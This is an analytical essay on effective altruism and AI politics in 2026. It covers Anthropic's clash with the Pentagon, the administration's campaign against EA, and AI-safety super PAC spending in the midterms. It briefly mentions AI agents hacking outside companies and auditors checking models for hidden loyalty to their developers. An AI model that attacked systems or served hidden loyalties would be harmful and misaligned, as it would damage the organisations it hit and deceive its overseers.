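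Anthropic found allies outside the left. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former civilian heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists only one brief for the government, Thayer's. A general rule can evidently attract a broad coalition even when the president calls it partisan, although this coalition has so far lost in Washington.

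### How close Anthropic is to EA

Anthropic is a company, not an EA organisation, and its leaders disclaim the label. Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, has said that EA is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, has said he is not a member of the movement.

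Anthropic does have links to EA. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who now works at Anthropic. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. He also cites a report that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to Anthropic's rival OpenAI in 2017. Many of Anthropic's ideas and people came through EA, but the company's decisions are not EA's, and CEA could not have accepted or refused the Pentagon's terms.

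### The September campaign

In mid-September 2026 Amodei said that companies should "pace" the development of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown after AI agents hacked outside companies. Shares in chip makers fell. Trump replied that the danger was a hoax, and the Pentagon posted a picture of him with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy in a series of such posts.

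Michael then told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's lead AI adviser but still advised Trump, said groups linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". News reports often quoted Hegseth alongside them, but his remarks about EA date from the February dispute.

The following week a memo about EA circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo report that a political adviser to Trump who did not work there wrote it. The memo names both Amodeis among the people who built EA's network and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". This exaggerates Dario Amodei's part, since other people started the movement's main organisations.

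Most of the attacks mix an argument about AI policy with one about party or culture:

| Source | About AI policy | About party or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, February | A supplier wants "veto power" over the military | "Silicon Valley ideology" |
| Trump, September | AI risk is a hoax that pleases China | Likens it to "Transgender for Everyone" |
| Pentagon post | America will stay "AI DOMINANT" | "Americanism" |
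| Sacks | Tougher rules would handicap the US | "globalist institutions" |
| White House memo | EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" | "shrimp over families", abortion, veganism |

Some of the cultural attacks have substance. The memo's author accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens". Impartial concern ranks neither group above the other, so "over" is wrong. But a dollar usually saves more lives in poor countries than in America, so donors who follow the principle send much of their money abroad. Someone who thinks a country owes more to its own citizens has a real disagreement with EA, and political neutrality cannot resolve it.

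### Would safety rules concentrate power?

The critics' strongest argument is that AI safety rules could concentrate power, which is what EA itself fears. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, quotes Sacks's claim that talk of safety serves "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". The reasoning is roughly this. If companies need a government licence to train a powerful model, large ones can afford the lawyers and tests but many small ones cannot, so fewer firms control the technology. Licensing officials can favour companies that please the president and delay those that do not. An international licensing body would be even less accountable to voters. And if American companies slow down, China may take the lead.

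The Anthropic dispute is good evidence for part of this. Congress wrote the supply chain laws to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, and Lin found that officials had used one of these laws to punish a critic. An administration willing to do that could misuse a licensing law the same way. Advocates of regulation who regard Trump as a threat to democracy have particular reason to worry about giving his appointees new powers over AI.

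The argument is much weaker against other kinds of rules. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance takes power away from officials. Requiring developers to publish test results, or to let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, gives officials little discretion over who may build a model. Having no rules also concentrates power, because it leaves the decisions with a few companies.

A pause that bound only American companies would help their Chinese rivals, but an international pause would not if each country could verify the other's compliance. Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Limiting surveillance of Americans would do little to help China, though a ban on autonomous weapons might help it if China built them.

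Sacks also suspects that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. Altman, Hassabis and Musk called for a slowdown too, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's call was a scheme to get ahead of them. The four companies could still share an interest in such rules, because all are established and might benefit if newcomers could not afford to comply.

### The charge from the left

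Critics on the left sided with neither Trump nor EA. Futrelle mocked the administration's theory as conspiratorial and doubted that "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires exist, but he thought EA's excesses were far worse than a tendency to predict doom. Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. On this view, promising to do good later gives billionaires an excuse to accumulate wealth and power now.

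Williams (2026) made a related complaint, without the focus on class, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argued that EA had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

EA's ties to the industry and Sam Bankman-Fried's career both support these critics' view. An effective altruist who owns shares in an AI company, or hopes to work for one, has a reason to prefer mild rules. But the events of 2026 are harder to explain if EA exists to serve the industry. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue rather than drop two limits, and AI investors such as Sacks want EA to have less influence. A defender of the theory could answer that appearing responsible is also worth money to a company preparing to sell shares.

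The right describes EA as an enemy of the AI industry, while the left says it serves the industry. The strongest forms of these charges contradict each other, but both sides object that a small, unelected network has too much influence over AI. EA can't answer that objection by showing that it backs no party.

### How EA's leaders responded

Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, responded as though the trouble were mostly a misunderstanding. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity because people were now curious. He also said that equating EA with AI safety would be false, since global health and development had received much more money for many years.

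Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it good that EA has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He added that the movement had become large enough to influence the world, and that people were noticing.

Neither man criticised Trump or a political party in these remarks, so both stayed well within the neutrality norm. The tone suits a charity that wants donors from every party. But a clearer explanation will not win over nationalists who already understand EA's principle and reject it.

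The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, was much blunter. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he called the attacks "bad faith" and accused the administration of cutting aid to the world's poorest people to pay for tax cuts for the rich. He cited research suggesting the cuts had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He contrasted this with GiveWell's record of directing $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. He also mocked Trump's approval ratings and advised the administration to spend less time attacking people before the midterm elections.

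Singer published this on 20 October, two weeks before the vote. He didn't ask anyone to vote for or against a candidate, and Trump was not on the ballot. He also wrote under his own name, which the norm allows. But he described EA as a movement he had helped to launch, so a Republican reader could easily take his view as the movement's. The facts about aid are central to EA's work, and Singer could have stated them without mentioning Trump's popularity, which has no bearing on whether the policy was wrong.

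### Whether neutrality protected the movement

Neutrality did not prevent the attacks. CEA had backed no party, and Davidson and colleagues had left Trump's name out of their report on coups. Anthropic's refusal in February and the AI companies' warnings in September provoked the administration, and an EA charity could have stopped neither. An organisation can't control the conduct of everyone whom outsiders associate with it, and the memo's author built the case against EA from marriages, former jobs and Bankman-Fried.

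This is a poor test of neutrality, though, because EA never looked very neutral. Most of its members lean left, and its largest funders pledged millions of dollars to oppose Trump in 2016. Nobody knows what would have happened to a movement with as many Republicans as Democrats, or to one that had campaigned against Trump for years.

Four well-known men called for a slowdown, and Trump's allies made Amodei the face of it. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy foil because of his politics as well as his concern with safety, and that the White House thought Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". This suggests that a partisan image makes an attack more likely once a policy dispute has begun. But Amodei had also fought the Pentagon in court all year, so his politics may not have been the deciding factor.

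Agreeing with the government, or having something it needs, seems to protect an organisation better than neutrality does. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. In April, weeks after declaring Anthropic a security risk, the administration was discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding weaknesses in software. A malaria charity has nothing comparable to offer. It could have avoided criticism over AI by cutting ties with people who work on AI risk, but a charity can keep those ties without favouring any party.

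The campaign may also have failed to persuade the public. Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Singer cites a poll in which more than two thirds of respondents were concerned about how fast AI was developing, and another in which most people familiar with EA's principles supported EA.

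None of these figures measures the campaign's effect. Measuring a rise in concern requires asking the same question before and after the campaign. Even then, the campaign began just as AI agents were hacking companies and the heads of the leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown, either of which could have frightened people on its own. The result on support for EA has a different weakness, because people who know a movement's principles often already liked it. A better test would repeat Zhang's experiment on *Nature* with the "Americanism" post in place of the endorsement, ask about EA and AI regulation, and report results separately for each party.

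Results by party matter because a national average can hide polarisation. If a poll surveyed equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and Democrats became 10 points more worried while Republicans became 10 points less worried, the average would stay the same, but a law on AI safety would be much harder to pass. Most Republicans in *Politico*'s September survey still favoured stopping work on a dangerous AI, so the campaign had not yet turned them against caution on that question.

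## How organisations and donors have arranged political work, up to the 2026 midterms

CEA and other charities could not legally take sides in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but people in and around EA still did a good deal of political work, which they divided among organisations with different legal forms. Every arrangement requires someone to judge particular politicians, and the arrangements differ mainly in who does this.

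| Arrangement | Example | Who judges the politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Research that names no party | Forethought | The reader |
| Charity evaluation | Power for Democracies | The evaluator, when it picks countries and groups |
| Grantmaking | Coefficient Giving | Mostly the groups that receive grants |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | The person who takes the job |
| A 501(c)(4) with super PACs | Public First Action | Its leaders |
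| Private giving | Jacob Eliosoff, an investor in New York | The donor |

### Work that leaves candidates out

Research that names no party, such as Forethought's, is cheap, and politicians on any side can use it. The $4 million round of grants on power concentration that 80,000 Hours found was about a quarter of what AI safety groups spent on one congressional candidate in 2026. But the research has an effect only if someone with power acts on it.

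The German donation platform Effektiv Spenden offers a fund for protecting democracy, and the charity evaluator Power for Democracies looks for the groups that do this best in different countries. German tax law bars charities from spending money to support political parties. A German charity could not pay for an election campaign even if that were the best way to save a democracy, but it can pay people to monitor courts or investigate corruption.

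The results of such work are hard to measure because success means something did not happen. Suppose a programme cuts a country's yearly risk of democratic breakdown from 5% to 4%. The chance of getting through ten years without a breakdown rises only from 60% to 66%. An evaluator who watched one country for a decade would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the programme worked. Evaluators have to look at intermediate results, such as whether judges kept their independence, and estimate how much those matter. They also have to decide how far lessons from one country apply in another, which is important here because the researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry most about the United States.

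Grantmakers can fund political research without adopting its conclusions. Coefficient Giving did this with much of the research on coups, which Davidson and Finnveden published as their own view. This distance only partly protects a funder, because its choice of projects is also a political signal, as the Forum complaint about Coefficient Giving dropping right-wing groups showed. The pledges that Coefficient Giving's main donors made against Trump are also public.

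Coefficient Giving also has a potential conflict of interest unrelated to political parties. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a longstanding funder of AI safety groups with close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues count AI company executives among the people who might seize power. A funder close to such executives may find it awkward to pay for work that treats them as a threat, and critics on the left have good reason to ask whether this affects Coefficient Giving's grants.

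### Career advice that sends people into campaigns

80,000 Hours has gone furthest among EA's charities in encouraging electoral work. In its review of careers in US electoral politics, it calls such work "a great option for many people" and describes two paths, running for office and helping others win.

The case for both is that who holds office matters greatly for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that a few capable people can change who wins. Control of Congress often depends on close races in a handful of districts. After a tied vote in 2017, a random draw decided which party controlled Virginia's lower house. Good candidates are also surprisingly scarce, since the pay is low and many capable people dislike asking for money. Fewer than one in ten members of the House have a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. For people who expect AI to transform the world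 soon, elections also have the advantage of producing results within a year or two.

80,000 Hours also answers the old objection that political effort on one side only provokes effort on the other. It argues that campaigns are not efficient enough for this to happen reliably, that many seats go almost uncontested, and that thoughtful people in every party would improve politics whoever won. The last argument requires recruits from both parties, and 80,000 Hours tries to serve both by listing job boards for Democrats and for Republicans. Its examples of useful legislators are Scott Wiener, the California Democrat who wrote an AI safety bill that a Democratic governor vetoed, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in AI and chairs a bipartisan AI task force.

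Charity law prevents 80,000 Hours from recommending particular candidates or parties. It can tell readers that control of the government "affects the health of the democratic system itself", but not which party they should help. As an example of an election's consequences wearing down democratic norms, it cites Republican senators' refusal in 2016 to hold hearings for Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. A conservative might object to that example. Because EA's members lean left by about 16 to 1, even formally neutral advice will probably send far more of them to Democratic campaigns than to Republican ones.

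Fellowships on preserving American democracy would face the same legal limit. A charity may pay fellows to study the courts or help officials run elections, but it may not lend them to a candidate.

80,000 Hours warns that campaign staff tend to absorb their party's priorities, and may end up working for the party's success rather than for the cause that brought them in. It also warns that working for a Republican makes it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa. Someone hoping to advise governments of either party on AI could lose half of those chances by taking a partisan job.

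The claim most open to doubt is that a reader of 80,000 Hours has a good chance of being a better official than whoever they would replace. 80,000 Hours admits that people who disagree about which problems are most pressing might not accept this. Carrick Flynn's supporters believed something similar in 2022, but Oregon voters preferred a state legislator they knew. That race fits better with the review's argument that campaign money matters less than people assume, partly because donors give it late and each extra dollar buys less once a campaign has plenty.

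### A nonprofit with a super PAC for each party

Groups that want to back candidates need a different legal form. The largest such group favouring AI regulation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its affiliated super PACs do the campaigning, with Jobs and Democracy supporting Democrats and Defending Our Values supporting Republicans.

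Axios reported that the nonprofit Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July statement, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift may be used to influence an election for any federal, state or local office.

Few people knew about this condition at first. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, learned of it in April when it asked whether the first gift broke a law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, most news reports, including Transformer's own, had assumed Anthropic was paying for campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argued that this mistake had probably helped Public First, because politicians who favour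 regulation are braver if they think a rich company will defend them.

The restriction limits Anthropic's money less than it seems to, because money that can't be spent on campaigns can still raise the amount a group may legally spend on them. People usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to spend less than half its budget on election campaigns. Under that reading, a group with $20 million in unrestricted funds could spend just under $10 million on campaigns. If a donor gave it another $20 million for public education only, it could spend nearly all of its original $20 million on campaigns.

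The boundary between education and campaigning is also unclear. Transformer described a Public First Action advertisement that told viewers New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. The group could plausibly count this as education because the advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote.

Another weakness is that outsiders can't fully trace the money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit, passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in a single quarter. The super PAC must name the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit does not have to name its own donors publicly. Effective altruists have particular reason to dislike this after Sam Bankman-Fried's secret gifts, because their movement is suspected of buying influence. Some donors are public,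 however, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money.

### Who spent what in 2026

Transformer's tracker is the most convenient record of the spending. It collects new filings from the Federal Election Commission every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, and divides the groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses the tracker's figures to report that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by groups that want light regulation. In April, Transformer had expected the groups that want more regulation to be outspent.

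Other totals differ because they count different things. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats. In mid-October Curi reported $48 million from AI safety groups and individual donors. That is more than Transformer's later figure for the same camp, probably because it includes individuals' direct gifts to candidates.

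Gage usefully splits the "pro-safety" camp in two, since its members want different things.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Record in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | One light national law that overrides state laws | Lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly safe seats |
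| Public First network (AI safety) | Public First Action; Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Binding rules for the most powerful AI systems | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populist) | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they opposed lost |

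None of these groups is an EA organisation. The safety camp has ties to EA through some of its donors, most clearly Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's EA community. Other donors Curi names include a researcher at OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. By contrast, Democratic organisers founded the populist group Guardrails Alliance, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps to lead another, Tomorrow Together. Trackers and hostile politicians may mistakenly count the populist groups' money as EA money.

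The two kinds of spending are harder to separate exactly. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October, but that figure, from Curi, covers both its super PAC and its own 501(c)(4), and not all of the money went to campaigns.

The safety camp's money was also split very unevenly between the parties. It spent by far the most, about $15 million, supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. That was roughly a third of all spending by safety and populist super PACs. It spent much less on individual Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists $960,000 for Rhett Marques in Alabama and $263,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, both in their primaries. Defending Our Values, the network's Republican arm, had only about $315,000 left at midyear.

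Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on this contest. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) put the rival camps' spending at $27 million and quoted Lasher's victory speech, in which he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". As in Flynn's race, the donors' favourite lost to someone who might have agreed with them on policy, though this time the winner had publicly promised not to listen to them.

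Curi reported that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. That is more than half of what the whole pro-regulation camp spent through super PACs. The revolt may have been one of the most useful things safety advocates did, at no cost to them, and no election law limits what employees may say to their boss.

### Why the victories prove little

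A political group can achieve a high win rate by mostly backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

AI groups also spent money on uncompetitive primaries. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $1.2 million on two Texas candidates whose races were never close. According to CNBC, by mid-2026 Leading the Future had won 25 of the 26 decided primaries in which it backed a candidate, and Public First had won 10 of 11. The two networks have opposite aims, so their win rates can't both be proof that voters shared their views on AI.

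The general election was even harder to interpret because the Democrats did so well. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took control of the House and the Senate and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats. Gage puts the number of House seats they flipped at more than 40. The four Public First network Democrats whom Gage names as winners, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, all ran with this national swing in their favour. Of the five Republicans, only Ricketts won. The swing is a more plausible explanation for this split than a large difference in how well the network campaigned for each party.

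Ricketts's victory isn't strong evidence that the network's spending works either, because Public First spent its $263,000 on his primary. In the general election, Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

The populists' record looks better, since all 11 of their campaigns against a candidate succeeded. But both groups opposed Jon Husted, who lost the Ohio Senate race, so the 11 campaigns had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine already had a 90% chance of losing in such a bad year for the party, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time without any help from AI campaigners. Races in a wave year tend to move together, which makes nine losses more likely. Guardrails Alliance opposed the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. The national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, but many other things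 could have decided a single race.

Husted's defeat also shows that large sums can fail. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on his side of the race.

Polls provide some evidence that AI mattered to voters. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite one in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people cited other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and a war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks were writing for the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which had good reason to claim a victory, but they still thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the results. People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did, and the question did not separate concern about AI's dangers from opposition to data centres.

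Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters were answering a single question. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, including in conservative areas. These results show hostility to part of the AI industry in places where both parties have supporters, but not whether those voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who proposed audits of military AI.

A proper test would compare candidates who received the money with similar candidates of the same party who did not. If Democrats in comparable districts gained six points without AI money and seven with it, the money might have added about one point. Even that could be an overestimate, since skilled donors choose candidates who are already likely to do well. The best evidence would come from a group that listed several suitable races and picked at random which to enter, but donors who think the stakes are enormous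 are unlikely to agree to that.

Losses are just as ambiguous. Four Republicans backed by the safety camp lost, but their party was losing across the country, so the defeats don't show that conservative voters dislike AI regulation. The network still has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect.

### Regulation or protection from authoritarianism

Very little of this money seems to have been aimed at stopping a government from using AI to hold on to power. In February Anthropic said its first gift to Public First Action would promote safeguards, job growth, child protection and transparency, and keep important technology from America's adversaries. In July it asked for laws requiring companies to test their most dangerous models and submit them to independent evaluation, with penalties for breaking the rules. It mentioned authoritarianism only once, to argue that export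 controls on chips would keep democracies' technology from advancing "authoritarian AI" abroad.

The omission is striking because the company had spent the year fighting its own government over mass surveillance. A group that needs Republican candidates may find it hard to warn of abuses at home, since Republicans would take the warning as an attack on their president. If so, the need to work with both parties has limited what the group says, and donors who gave because they feared the wider danger have paid for work on the part that both parties can discuss.

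Some of the laws that Public First wants would help with both problems. An independent evaluator who checks whether a model could help build a weapon might also check it for a hidden loyalty to its developer. The group opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate national safeguards, and states that can pass their own laws are a check on Washington. But Anthropic also wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. A president could turn that power against critics, as Judge Lin found the administration had done with the supply chain law. Whether these laws protect against authoritarianism depends on details that campaign advertisements rarely mention, such as who appoints the evaluator and whether a court can review a ban.

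The populist groups come closer to addressing AI-enabled authoritarianism. By Gage's summary, they believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, which is close to a concern about power concentration. But they target companies and the politicians who take industry money, and say much less about soldiers, spies and emergency powers.

Many individual donors had a related motive. They told Curi that they cared less about party or particular policies than about industry money frightening candidates into silence. Eliosoff had watched the crypto industry do this in 2024 and did not want to see it again. Their concern is about concentrated power, and Lechterman's most permissive remedy, spending to counter someone else's undue influence, would seem to allow their donations. A sceptic could answer that in the Bores race one group of rich technology people spent $15 million to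 counter another group's $8 million, and Manhattan voters could fairly have wondered which group's influence needed countering.

### Whether giving to both parties can serve the cause

80,000 Hours distinguishes two ways an election matters. The first is the winner's character, since politicians in the same party differ widely in judgement and in how seriously they take AI. The second is which party controls the chamber, because that party decides what comes to a vote.

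Bipartisan giving works well for the first purpose. AI rules need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future has pointed out, so their supporters need allies in both parties. They need even more support across parties for a law that limits the president, such as one requiring shared command of military AI. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Even people who think Trump is the main danger would need many Republican votes to pass such a law before he leaves office.

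For the second purpose, getting Congress to check this president, gifts to both parties tend to cancel out. If a donor helps one Democrat and one Republican in equally close general elections, and raises each candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point, the expected balance of the chamber doesn't change. Yet that balance determines who can investigate a president. Franzen notes that the Democrats' victory lets them open investigations, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees. A Republican who won with AI safety money might vote for audits but also help elect leaders who would never issue a subpoena.

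Primaries in safe seats avoid most of this conflict. If a Republican is certain to win a district, a donor can help choose which Republican without affecting control of the House. Bright Line Watch's July survey suggests that these contests could matter a great deal for democracy. Public First supported Republicans in primaries, but it chose them for their views on AI regulation, and a candidate who favours testing AI models won't necessarily defy a president of the same party.

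Donors could ask candidates in both parties the same questions. Would you vote to stop any one person from commanding a large force of military robots, even if your own party held the White House? Would you support a hearing if an agency used AI to watch journalists? A group that published the questions and funded people who gave good answers would apply one standard to everyone. In practice the standard would still favour the opposition, because it is easier to promise to restrain a president from the other party. To treat both parties fairly, donors would need to give more weight to promises that are harder to make, and keep monitoring politicians after power changes hands.

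Some advocates think the attempt at balance is mistaken. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders and the Trump administration are at odds with public opinion on AI, and that Democrats should boldly take up the position they have left open. That strategy is clearer to voters and fits Garrison Lovely's argument that campaigners worry too much about polarisation. But it may leave supporters of AI rules without allies when Republicans next control Congress. Guardrails has also annoyed some Democrats, who warn that its attacks on members of their party could elect Republicans less willing to regulate.

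Giving to both parties has not earned donors much goodwill from the government either. Anthropic announced its first gift to a bipartisan group in February 2026, the same month Hegseth accused it of hiding behind effective altruism. The gift did not cause that quarrel and could hardly have settled it. But donors who give to both parties in the hope of being left alone should not expect the president to track how evenly they give. Gage's results also make the record look more Democratic than the donors intended, because the Democrats they backed won and most of the Republicans did not.

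The two purposes probably need separate organisations. A bipartisan group can work for rules that bind every president, and would become more useful to Republicans if a Democrat won in 2028 and Republicans began to worry about what a president could do with AI. Private donors who think a particular leader must be opposed can give openly to the other party's candidates in close general elections. The same person might do both, though officials who search the donor records will see that it is the same person.
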